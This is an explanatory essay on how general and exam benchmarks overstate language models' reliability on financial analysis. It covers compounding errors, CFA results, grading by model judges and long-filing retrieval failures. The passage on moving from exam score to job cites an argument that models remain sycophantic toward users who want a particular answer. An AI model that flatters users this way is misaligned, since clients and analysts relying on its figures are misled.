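# Why General Benchmarks Overstate the Reliability of Language Models in Finance

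## What a benchmark score measures and what financial work requires

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text or answer a question. Developers publish benchmark scores with each new model, and a bank or fund considering the model is likely to see them early on. The best-known scores are now above 90%. Scores on tests built from financial work are lower, in some cases much lower, partly because of the models and partly because of the tests.

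### Short questions with one answer

The best-known scores come from general benchmarks, which consist of short, self-contained questions, mostly in science, mathematics or general knowledge, each with one answer that a grader can check. A typical benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Expert validators answered each one correctly, while most non-experts did not. One of the worked examples in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page from a company that tests models, describes a population in which one person in 400 has a cancer that comes from a fully recessive gene variant. The task is to find the share of people who carry the variant but should not develop the cancer. The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. People with the cancer have two copies of the variant, so if its frequency is q, then q² = 1/400 and q = 0.05.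 Carriers have one copy, and their share is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 38/400.

Grading takes no judgement. A line of code finds the letter that follows the words "answer is" and compares it with the key.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads that leaderboard with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, reports 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. MMLU-Pro is broader, with 12,000 questions in 14 subjects and ten options per question, according to Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) with 92.38%. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median entrant gets four to six of the 15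 questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 98.13% in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), and the older GPT-5.2 scores 99.0% on the 2025 papers alone in Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*. Scores are also high in research-level mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of problems for professional mathematicians.

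Scores this close to the top leave little room to measure improvement. Vals AI no longer runs any of its three tests on new models, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because it was saturated, meaning that the best models had almost no room left to improve on it. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks from 0 to 1 for the room that remains. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, scored 0.63, while MMLU-Pro scored 0.17 and AIME 2025 scored 0.12. Tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years now stay hard for only months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

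These high scores may come partly from contamination, which Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines as test material turning up in training, so that a high score can reflect memory rather than skill. Memory cannot fully explain the scores, since models have also helped to solve previously unsolved problems. Scores also depend on the test set-up. In Vals AI's test, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with an older model answering the questions it refused. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that the score is 55.56% if the refusals count as failures. The refusals came in fields that the model's safeguards flag, and counting them as failures lowered its average across all of Vals AI's tests by only about a fifth of a point.

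The gene question is easy to grade for reasons that are easy to overlook. It is a few dozen words long and includes every fact the solver needs. The 400 was entered correctly. Exactly one option is correct, and the answer will be the same next year.

### One request to an analyst

An ordinary request to a credit analyst is to check whether a company is within the debt limit in its loan agreement, and whether it would still be if profits fell by a tenth. This request is shorter than the question about the gene, but it contains none of the facts needed to answer it.

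Those are in the company's filings, the documents a listed company must submit to its regulator. In the United States they include the annual report (10-K) and the quarterly report (10-Q). Each contains three financial statements. The income statement runs from revenue down to profit over a period. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on one day. The cash flow statement shows the cash that came in and went out over the period. Amounts at a date, such as debt, are called stocks, and amounts over a period, such as revenue, are called flows. A ratio between a stock and a flow makes sense only if the flow covers the right period.

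Suppose the loan agreement caps net debt (borrowings minus cash) at 3.5 times EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The agreement uses EBITDA for the trailing twelve months, meaning the most recent twelve regardless of the company's fiscal year. The June balance sheet shows borrowings of $1,500 million and cash of $210 million, so net debt is $1,290 million. The filings don't give EBITDA for the twelve months to June, so the analyst has to take last year's $400 million, add $220 million for the first half of this year and subtract $190 million for the first half of last year, which gives $430 million. The ratio is 3.0. If EBITDA falls by a tenth, to $387 million, the ratio rises to 3.3, which is still within the limit.

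Then the analyst reads the definitions in the loan agreement and finds that leases count as debt, which adds another $180 million. The ratio is now 3.4 today and 3.8 after the fall, which is a breach. A clause in a document not mentioned in the question has reversed the answer. The analyst will also have to recalculate the ratios when the September report brings new figures.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The gene question is fewer than a hundred tokens long. A 150-page annual report with 500 words a page is about 100,000 tokens, and the analyst's question requires at least two annual or quarterly reports plus the loan agreement. All the text a model receives with a question is its context, and the context window is the most it can take. As Türkoğlu points out, a window large enough to fit the documents does not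 guarantee that the model will use them reliably.

Some testers give the model the gold context, the passages that contain the answer. An analyst's software doesn't have these passages in advance, so it has to either use retrieval or run the model as an agent. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model. An agent works in steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a calculator. The software around the agent, called its harness, can affect the result considerably. For each task in its test of office projects, for example, Artificial Analysis gives agents up to 500 turns and a sealed computer without internet access.

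Grading also gets harder. Code that matches letters can't mark a memo about a loan agreement, so testers write a rubric, a list of separate checks such as whether the memo uses June debt, includes leases, and gives 3.8 after the fall. They can give partial credit for each check the answer meets, or score all-pass, where the answer counts only if it meets every check. The marking is often done by another language model, called a model judge, which can also make mistakes. In an early study that Türkoğlu describes, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better in 85% of cases without ties, and in closer to 70% when the models that wrote the answers were of similar quality. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three model judges from different companies for its office projects, to reduce any bias a judge may have toward its own family of models.

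### Three ways to overstate

For someone who has to sign the memo, reliability is how often a model gets a whole task right, run after run, under actual working conditions. Most published scores instead measure the share of questions a model gets right on an average run. The difference can be large. A model that scores 90% because it solves the same nine tasks in ten on every run will get 90% of tasks right on all of five runs. If it instead has a 90% chance of solving each task on each run, it will get only about 59% right on all five. Artificial Analysis uses the stricter measure for one of its tests for business and data analysts, running each of the 80 tasks five times.

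To say that general benchmarks overstate reliability in finance can mean three things, and any one of them could be true without the others.

General benchmarks can overstate a model's reliability in finance if the model is less accurate there. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place on CorpFin v2, a corporate finance test, with 71.83%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Vals AI also tested the model on MMLU Pro, where it scored 91.50%. The drop is larger still on GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents in ten fields. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra passes 33.2% of that test. These comparisons are suggestive, but they do not isolate the effect of finance, because the tests differ in subject, length, difficulty and scoring all at once, and GDP.pdf uses all-pass scoring. To measure how much document length or financial content lowers accuracy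 by itself, a tester has to vary that factor and keep the others constant.

Models can also rank differently on general and financial tasks, so a buyer who picks the winner on GPQA Diamond may pick the wrong model for filings. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Vals AI's GPQA table, while OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first three places on GDP.pdf. But the top GPQA scores are too close to rank the models reliably. Fewer than five questions separate first place from tenth, and Vals AI gives Claude Fable 5's score a margin of almost two points either way. Determining how well general scores predict finance scores requires a statistical analysis of many models, which a couple of leaderboards cannot provide.

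A model that is right 95% of the time gives five wrong answers in a hundred, and the score does not show which five. Unless the wrong answers look different, the user has to check all hundred to find them. Checking the gene question takes a minute with a pencil, while checking the loan question means reading the filings and the agreement, which takes most of an afternoon. Two models with the same score can leave their users with very different amounts of work if one flags uncertain answers and cites the pages it used and the other does neither.

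### How errors compound

The loan question has perhaps 20 steps, counting each figure to find, each period to match and each sum. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, it would get about 67% of memos entirely right, and at 95%, about 36%. To get 95% of memos entirely right, it would need about 99.7% accuracy per step.

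The same arithmetic helps explain the GDP.pdf result. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, about 13 each. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would meet all of them on about a third of the tasks, as GPT-6 Astra does. The true rate per criterion may well be different, since some tasks have more criteria than others and failures tend to cluster. But the same work can score in the nineties when graded by criterion and in the thirties when graded by whole task.

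In practice, errors are often not independent. A model that opens the wrong year's report, or reads thousands as millions, gets many figures wrong at once. If each of the 20 steps is still right 98% of the time overall, the share of fully correct memos can range from 60%, when no two errors fall in the same memo, to 98%, when all 20 steps fail together. Clustering therefore raises the share of fully correct memos above the 67% given by the formula, but the remaining memos contain more errors. Those errors are also harder to spot, because figures from the same wrong year are consistent with one another. Asking the model again may not help if it opens the same wrong report each time.

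Other factors that the formula leaves out matter as much. If the 98% comes from short questions, the actual success rate may be lower than the formula gives, because the same step can be harder when the figure is in the middle of a long filing. The rate may also be higher, because an agent that notices its balance sheet does not balance can fix the error. The formula gives a baseline, but finding the actual rate requires testing the whole task.

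### What a proof checker adds

Mathematics is the clearest case in which long work can be reliable even though small error rates compound. A proof can be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a model made an average of one error per 100,000 lines, independently, its chance of writing a million-line proof without an error would be about one in 22,000. But once the computer has accepted the proof, people can rely on it regardless of those odds.

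The checker rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before, so the model can make many mistakes and try again without any of them reaching the reader. A proof's length is therefore no longer a reason to doubt it. Epoch AI describes the same rule in ProofBench, a theorem-proving benchmark that gives a model up to 40 turns to find a proof. The checker then accepts or rejects the proof, with no partial credit. People still have to check only that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant, and ProofBench's makers vet those statements beforehand.

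Most financial answers have no formal statement to check against. Nobody has written "within its debt limit" in a form that a computer can test against a company's filings, and loan agreements may define debt differently from one company to the next. Some automatic checks catch copying and arithmetic errors: assets must equal liabilities plus equity, subtotals must add up, and the cash flow statement must explain the change in cash. But last year's balance sheet also balances, and a ratio that leaves out leases can still be calculated correctly. To catch either mistake, someone has to go back to the documents, which is much of the work the user hoped to hand over.

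## Professional exam questions: the CFA tests

Models might do worse on financial work only because they know less about finance than about physics. Professional exams are a good test of this because they change the subject but keep the questions short. The best-known exam for investment analysts is the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, which has three levels. Successful candidates report studying more than 300 hours for each level, and most candidates fail. In May 2026, 39% passed Level I and 43% passed Level II, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program candidate exam results* (2026). In August, 47% passed Level III, according to the Free Press Journal's *CFA Level III Results 2026 Out At cfainstitute.org* (2026).

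### The exam as a benchmark

Level I has 180 standalone questions with three options each, and candidates have about 90 seconds per question. An example question in CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level I exam* asks for a basic assumption of technical analysis, the practice of forecasting prices from past prices. The answer is that prices move in lasting patterns. Level II has 22 short cases, each with four multiple-choice questions. Level III also has 22 cases, but half of them require written answers.

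*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 980 questions from eight mock exams. There were 540 questions from Level I, 176 from Level II and 264 from Level III, half of which needed written answers. The real exams are secret, so the Level I and II questions came from CFA Institute's practice packs and the Level III questions came from AnalystPrep, a company that sells exam preparation.

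CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass marks either, so the study used estimates. A model passes Level I with 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic, and Level II with 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. For Level III it needs an average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written parts. Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues based the rules for the first two levels largely on scores that candidates reported on Reddit (*Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, 2023).

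The table gives each model's results in percent, using the better of two scores: one from prompting the model for the answer alone and one from prompting it for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 48.3 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
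| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 | 93.2 | 81.8 | 92.0 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro has the top Level I score, 97.6%, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as a Level II result. GPT-5 has the top Level II score, 94.3%. On Level III, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads in multiple choice with 86.4%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro leads in the written answers with 92.0% of the points. The six models from DeepSeek-V3.1 down, all now more than a year old, pass all three levels.

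Models improved quickly on the CFA exams. In 2023 Callanan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored at best 63.0% on Level I and 47.6% on Level II, and concluded that it would probably fail both. GPT-4 passed Level I and was borderline on Level II, with 57.4% when it answered directly and 61.4% when it reasoned step by step. *The State of the Art of Large Language Models* (Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues, 2024), which Patel and colleagues also cite, reports that GPT-4o earned only 46.2% on the written part of Level III. GPT-4o did much better in the later test, perhaps because the mock papers and the model version were different.

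### How much finance the models know

On Levels I and II the best scores are about as high as those on general benchmarks, so the financial subject barely lowers the best models' scores on short questions. Level III is harder for them, and missing knowledge seems to be part of the reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from official mock exams, with and without five passages from the official curriculum alongside each question. The passages left o1's Level I score at 94.8% but raised its Level III score from 79.1% to 87.7%.

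Short calculations are no longer much of an obstacle. The older GPT-4o correctly answered 45% of the calculation questions and 80% of the conceptual ones, while o1 correctly answered 93% and 91%.

But the format is far closer to the gene question than to the loan question. In the mock exams that Patel and colleagues used, a Level I prompt averages 152 tokens, and a Level II prompt, including its case, averages 1,111. A 100,000-token annual report is about 90 times as long as the Level II prompt. Level I has about one table for every six questions, and Level II has 1.3 per question. Only 22% of Level I questions and 41% of Level II questions require a calculation. Test-takers also don't have to search for the facts. According to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level III exam*, Level III candidates must answer every question from the information in the case, so the case is a kind of gold context.

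Scoring by question also does not show how often a model gets a whole case right. GPT-5's 94.3% on Level II means about ten wrong answers across 44 cases. The model gets 34 cases (77%) entirely right if each error falls in a different case, and 41 (93%) if the errors fall in as few cases as possible.

### What guessing earns

Random guessing gets about a third of three-option questions right. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/3, so k = (3s − 1)/2. A score of 97.6% on Level I then corresponds to k = 96%, and 94.3% on Level II to k = 91%. The correction is larger for lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.4% on Level III becomes 80%, and GPT-3.5's 47.6% on Level II in 2023 becomes 21%.

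A model that only guesses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 60% on an 88-question Level II exam. But guessing reduces how much a model needs to know, because one that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 60%. It might need to know even less, since a model that can always rule out one of the three options can expect to get half the questions right without knowing any answer for certain.

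Unlike an analyst's client, the exam supplies three possible answers to each question. It also gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. There is no penalty for wrong answers, so CFA Institute advises candidates to answer every question, and Level I never offers "cannot determine" or "not enough information" as an option. In a credit memo, a confident wrong figure can do more harm than a blank, so some newer tests remove a premise from exam questions to see whether models notice.

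### Practice questions in the training data

Contamination could also have raised the scores. The mock exams are fairly new and behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases or discussions of them may have reached the training data. Callanan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that neither had memorised the mock papers used in their study, but this does not rule out memorisation by newer models trained on newer data.

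Rewording the questions is another way to check. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) did this in another profession, and even the best models' scores fell. The models may have memorised the original wording, or they may be sensitive to phrasing more generally. Either would make exam scores overstate how well models perform at work, where requests are worded in many ways.

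The curriculum experiment is some evidence that o1 had not memorised the Level III answers. If it had, textbook passages would have added little to its score, but they added almost nine points. On Level I they added nothing, which is consistent with o1 having either memorised the exam or learned the syllabus well.

Learning the syllabus makes the exam a favourable case for language models. It is not cheating, and human candidates also practise on mock papers. CFA Institute's *AI Can Pass the CFA® Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025) argues that AI should do well on this kind of exam because the body of knowledge is well defined, similar training material is plentiful and the format hardly changes.

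### Marking the written answers

Gemini 3.0 Pro's 92.0% on the written part of Level III is less certain than the multiple-choice scores, because another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marked the answers. It compared each answer with a reference answer and a rubric and awarded whole points, with partial credit. Patel and colleagues warn that model judges tend to favour long answers. Gemini's score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when it was prompted to include its reasoning, and some of that rise may be due to the longer answers.

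Another comparison suggests that model judges can also be too strict. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader mark the same 989 Level III answers from 23 models. The human's marks averaged 68.4% and GPT-4.1's averaged 62.8%, and the two agreed exactly on about 70% of answers. GPT-4.1 marked its own answers 14.1 points lower than the human did, but marked o4-mini's 3.3 points higher. It ranked o4-mini first, while the human ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and o4-mini third. With only one human grader, it's hard to say which was right, but the leading models passed under both. A model judge therefore seems good enough to establish a pass, but much less reliable for ranking the top models.

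The reference answers can be wrong too. Patel and colleagues attribute an error to GPT-5 on a question about carried interest, the manager's share of a private equity fund's profit above a minimum return. The fund raises $200 million, returns $500 million over ten years and charges a 2% annual fee. Subtracting the capital and $40 million of fees leaves a profit of $260 million, which GPT-5 used. The reference answer starts from $240 million, and nothing in the case as printed explains why. GPT-5 also calculated the minimum return differently from the reference answer, so its answer would have been marked wrong anyway. But the $240 million figure looks like a label error, meaning a wrong reference answer in a benchmark. When a model misses only a few questions in a hundred, a handful of label errors can account for a good part of those misses.

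### Why ethics stayed difficult

Ethics was the weakest topic for the newer models on the first two levels. With step-by-step prompts, the six models together missed 28% of the ethics questions on Level II and 7% of the others. On Level I the figures were 11% and under 4%. Level II had only 24 ethics questions, so each one counts for about four percentage points of a single model's ethics score. On Level III the models did worst in performance measurement, where they missed 57% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 24% in ethics. GPT-5 got only three of the 12 performance measurement questions right, fewer than guessing would get on average. The Level III pass rule has no minimum for each topic, so a low score in one topic does not by itself fail a model.

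In one exam question, an analyst and his supervisor develop a portfolio model for personal use and show it to their employer, who says it doesn't meet the firm's needs. They then accept an outside offer for it and tell the employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the professional standards by not getting written consent first. According to the reference answer, neither had, because they had offered the model to the firm first and disclosed the sale. GPT-5's answer cited relevant standards but gave too little weight to what the two had told their employer and when.

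Supplying passages from the curriculum did little to improve ethics scores in the tests by Yao and colleagues. On Level II ethics, GPT-4o stayed at 70.0% and o3-mini at 58.3%, while o1 fell from 88.3% to 85.0%. The problem seems to be applying a written rule to a particular set of facts, not ignorance of the rule, and a calculator can't help with that. Ethics is not a weak topic for every model, however. Without the passages, o1 scored about as well on Level II ethics as on Level II as a whole, and its weakest topic there was fixed income.

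### From exam score to job

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models "surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts". Yao and colleagues also draw conclusions about jobs from exam scores, suggesting that the advanced models' strong ethics results, above 93%, support using them for compliance monitoring. That figure holds for Level I, but o3-mini scored 58.3% on the Level II cases, which are closer to what a compliance officer sees.

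CFA Institute rejects the inference. Its head of education argued that passing an exam is not the same as applying knowledge in context or being accountable for the result (CFA Institute, 2025). The institute has a qualification to protect, and a reader makes a good objection in a comment under its October 2025 article. The reader argues that if the exam doesn't test judgement, the institute can't defend it by saying that good analysts have judgement. By the same reasoning, a pass is no better evidence of judgement in a human than in a model.

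But employers don't rely on the exam alone. The CFA charter also requires 4,000 hours of relevant work over at least 36 months, according to UWorld, another exam-preparation company. An employer can also reasonably assume that a person who passes can usually find last year's report or ask a colleague which definition of debt applies, but a model needs a separate test for each of those abilities. A model's exam scores are good evidence that it has much of the textbook knowledge expected of an analyst, but much weaker evidence that it can do the analyst's work.

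Direct tests of that work give lower scores. Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than any model in the CFA studies, leads Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* with 69.47% on analyst research tasks. A CFA Institute study from September 2026 found that the framing of a prompt changed some of the investment assessments made by nine OpenAI models, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). Kanokogi (2026), in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, argues that AI remains sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, despite its good exam results. Exam questions lack the pressure of a boss who hopes for a particular answer, such as that the company is within its debt limit.

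A model with these scores can define EBITDA and divide debt by it. If it still gets the loan question wrong, the cause is more likely to be how it used the documents, such as treating a half-year figure as a full-year one or missing the page that defines debt.

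## Longer documents: what happens when the excerpt becomes the whole filing

A tester can measure how much added length hurts a model's performance by keeping the question the same and changing only the amount of text that comes with it. Researchers first did this on a large scale for finance in 2024, using questions from a 2021 dataset built on short excerpts from company reports.

### From one page to a whole filing

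For *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions about the reports of S&P 500 companies. Each question comes with one page of a report. The researchers left out pages with more than one table and tables with more than 20 rows, and 59% of the questions need only one calculation. The best model at the time got 65% right, compared with 91% for finance professionals. TAT-QA, a similar dataset from the same year, has even shorter excerpts.

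*DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) took 7,437 of the FinQA questions and replaced the page supplied with each one with the full filing it came from. This increased the average text from under 700 words to about 123,000. One question asks what percentage of a company's share purchases in the last quarter of 2012 took place in December. The answer is 102,400 divided by 619,314, or 16.5%, whether the model receives one page or 150.

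The table below shows how much the length of the text varies between benchmarks. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, counted the tokens in FinQA, TAT-QA and their own benchmark, FinIndices, which tests calculations from full statements. *LEDGER* (2026) is a collection of complete annual reports. The CFA figures are for the mock exams used by Patel and colleagues, and the DocFinQA figure assumes three quarters of a word per token.

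| Benchmark | Text the model receives | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level I mock exams | A standalone question | 152 |
| TAT-QA | A table and a few paragraphs | 591 |
| FinQA | One page of a report | 1,004 |
| CFA Level II mock exams | A case and a question | 1,111 |
| FinIndices | Financial statements, often for several periods | 16,202 |
| LEDGER | A full annual report | about 126,000 |
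| DocFinQA | A full filing | about 165,000 |

GPT-3.5 answered about 67% of DocFinQA's development questions correctly when given the original page. When it had to rely on passages that search software found in the full filing, it got at most 41% right, and 43% on the test set. The software cut each filing into overlapping passages of about 500 tokens and ranked them by how well they matched the question. The best version of the software ranked the right passage first for 35% of test questions and in the top three for 55%.

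Those search failures are enough to explain the whole drop. If GPT-3.5 answered 67% of questions correctly when it had the right passage and none when it didn't, it would score 37% with three passages. It did slightly better, perhaps because some figures appear in more than one place.

Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 200 questions about filings of at least 100,000 tokens. Many of the filings were too long for its context window, so it read them in pieces. It got 23% right when it first extracted the relevant facts from each piece, and 20% when it revised a provisional answer as it read. With retrieval it got 47.5% right. People with some experience but no financial expertise, working without a search system, got 41%. These models are now several generations old, but a full filing is still harder than a page for the same reasons.

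### Why one number is harder to find than one odd sentence

A common test of a long context window, known as "needle in a haystack", is to hide an out-of-place sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. This is much easier than finding the right figure in a filing.

Longer documents are harder for language models partly because of how the models combine information. Most are transformers, which give every token in the context a weight, with the weights adding up to one. In simplified form, a token's weight is proportional to eˢ, where s is a score for its relevance at that point. Suppose the right token scores 10 and all the others score 0. The right token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 18% among 100,000.

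An unusual sentence can keep most of the attention weight in a long document because nothing else resembles it. A token that scores 15 keeps 97% of the weight even among 100,000 others, but if nine other tokens also score 15, the right one gets only 10%. Near-duplicates can therefore do more harm than length alone. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models have many layers that can sharpen the differences.

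Filings are full of near-duplicates. An annual report gives revenue for several years side by side, then again by segment and region, and often repeats it in the discussion of results. Loan agreements have the same problem. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a test on credit agreements that often run to more than 200 pages, includes a question about the debt ratio below which a borrower can make unlimited payouts and investments. Several tables look relevant, but only one contains the answer, 3.25 to 1.

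Gupta, Sharma and Zhao (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts*, built this difficulty into a test for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The models received lists of financial news items, ranging from 116 items in 4,000 tokens to 4,010 items in 128,000 tokens. They had to find every item about a given company, every item since a given date, or every item that met two such conditions. Near misses made up 10% to 20% of each list.

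The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's picks that are right) with recall (the share of the right items that it picks). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that picks 100 items to catch all ten right ones has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 is 18%.

On the simplest task, finding a company's news, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.99 at 4,000 tokens to 0.4 at 128,000. When the model also had to judge whether the news was good or bad for the company, F1 dropped to almost zero beyond 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, 42% of GPT-4 Turbo's responses to this harder task were degenerate, such as counting upwards through the item numbers instead of answering.

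### Where the text sits

Accuracy can also depend on where the question appears in the input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. When the other text consisted of solved maths problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8% of those placed in the middle. The newer MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 68%, while the other three new models changed by no more than four points.

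But all four new models still lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding text consisted of unsolved problems. Many errors came from neighbouring problems. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

A model that gives the answer to a neighbouring problem is making much the same mistake as one that takes revenue from the wrong year's column. But the experiment moved the whole problem, including the question. An analyst's question normally stays at the start or end of the prompt, and only the evidence is buried, so the drops could be much smaller in filings.

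The best place for the question also varies by model. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo did worse when the instructions came after the news items than when they came before. In early 2025 Vals AI found the opposite problem with OpenAI's o3 Mini, which tended to lose track of a question placed before about 150,000 tokens of text. Repeating the question at both ends adds few tokens, and for GPT-4 Turbo it worked about as well as putting it first.

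### Beyond 128,000 tokens

DocFinQA filings average about 165,000 tokens, so even a single filing can be too long for a 128,000-token window. Two reports and a loan agreement need more room still. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens on seven abilities, including retrieval, reasoning and understanding code. It also included two sets of realistic tasks at their original lengths. Each model gets one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million, with longer texts counting more in both.

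| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens (rank) | Score up to one million (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 (1) | 68.5 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 (2) | 70.5 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 (3) | 67.7 (3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 (4) | 58.2 (8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 (5) | 63.2 (4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 72.0 (7) | 63.1 (5) |

The average model's score was 24.3% lower over the longer range. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.5%) and largest for GLM-4.7 without reasoning (60.5%). Seven models moved at least two places in the ranking, so a ranking based on texts of up to 128,000 tokens can mislead a buyer who needs to load several reports.

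Averages also hide which abilities fail. Over the longer range, GPT-5.2 still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in its context, but its retrieval score, which would matter more to an analyst, fell from 88 to 47.

Some of the decline comes from text that the models never received, because the testers cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window. The practical result is the same for the user, but poor reading can't explain all of the 24.3%. Most of the tasks are also not financial.

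### Found but not used

In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) isolated the effect of document length in company filings, and their results suggest that a model can find a fact without using it. For each of twelve US companies, they wrote a risk disclosure, such as a settlement payment or a debt threshold in a loan agreement. They measured how much the disclosure changed the probability that the model would recommend selling, compared with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Then they lengthened the filing with unrelated text, leaving the information about the company unchanged.

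In a 2,000-token filing, the disclosure raised the sell probability of the researchers' main model by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became too small to distinguish from that of neutral text, and it remained so up to 128,000. But when asked about the disclosure directly, the model still stated the facts correctly for all twelve companies at full length. In a smaller test on 20 real annual reports, it also found every disclosure, yet removing the disclosure from the full report barely changed its judgement.

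No one knows the correct sell probability, so the 3.2 points may be too high or too low. But a fact that matters in a short filing shouldn't stop mattering because more unrelated text surrounds it. A bank that tests only whether its software can find facts would miss this failure.

Giving the model more time to reason did not help. Summarising the filing in pieces made things worse. The summaries left out the disclosure, which removed the effect even at 2,000 tokens. Restating the relevant facts in a structured form just before the decision did help, raising the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points. That is more than two and a half times the effect in the short filing, so the model may have been giving the restated facts too much weight. The method also depends on knowing which facts to restate.

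### Looking for errors in a prospectus

Proofreading requires reading even more of the document, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance what to look for. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 errors, plus a harder set of 24 very long documents. GPT-4o inserted the errors, such as impossible dates, wrong units and growth rates that contradict a table, and experts checked them. A model gets credit only if it quotes the sentence with the error and correctly names the error type.

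The best F1 for any model was 58% on stock research reports and 60% on industry reports, which are short. The best F1 fell to 45% on tender announcements, 17% on company bylaws, 15% on listing prospectuses and 9.5% on bond prospectuses. Human reviewers scored 64% overall, while the best model, GPT-4o, scored 48%.

Research notes and bond prospectuses differ in length, vocabulary, layout and the kinds of error the researchers planted. Regulatory documents were an exception to the pattern, with a score of 50%, and He and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had seen similar regulations in training.

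The long documents also contain far fewer errors per page. Documents in the main set average about four errors in 4,500 words, while those in the hard set have three or four in about 72,000. This lowers F1 even if a model reads every page equally well. Suppose it finds half the errors and raises one false alarm every 2,000 words. In a 4,500-word document with four errors, its F1 is 48%. In a 72,000-word document with 3.5 errors, its 36 false alarms bring F1 down to 8%. The low scores on prospectuses could therefore be largely due to the number of false alarms, although a compliance officer would still have to check them all.

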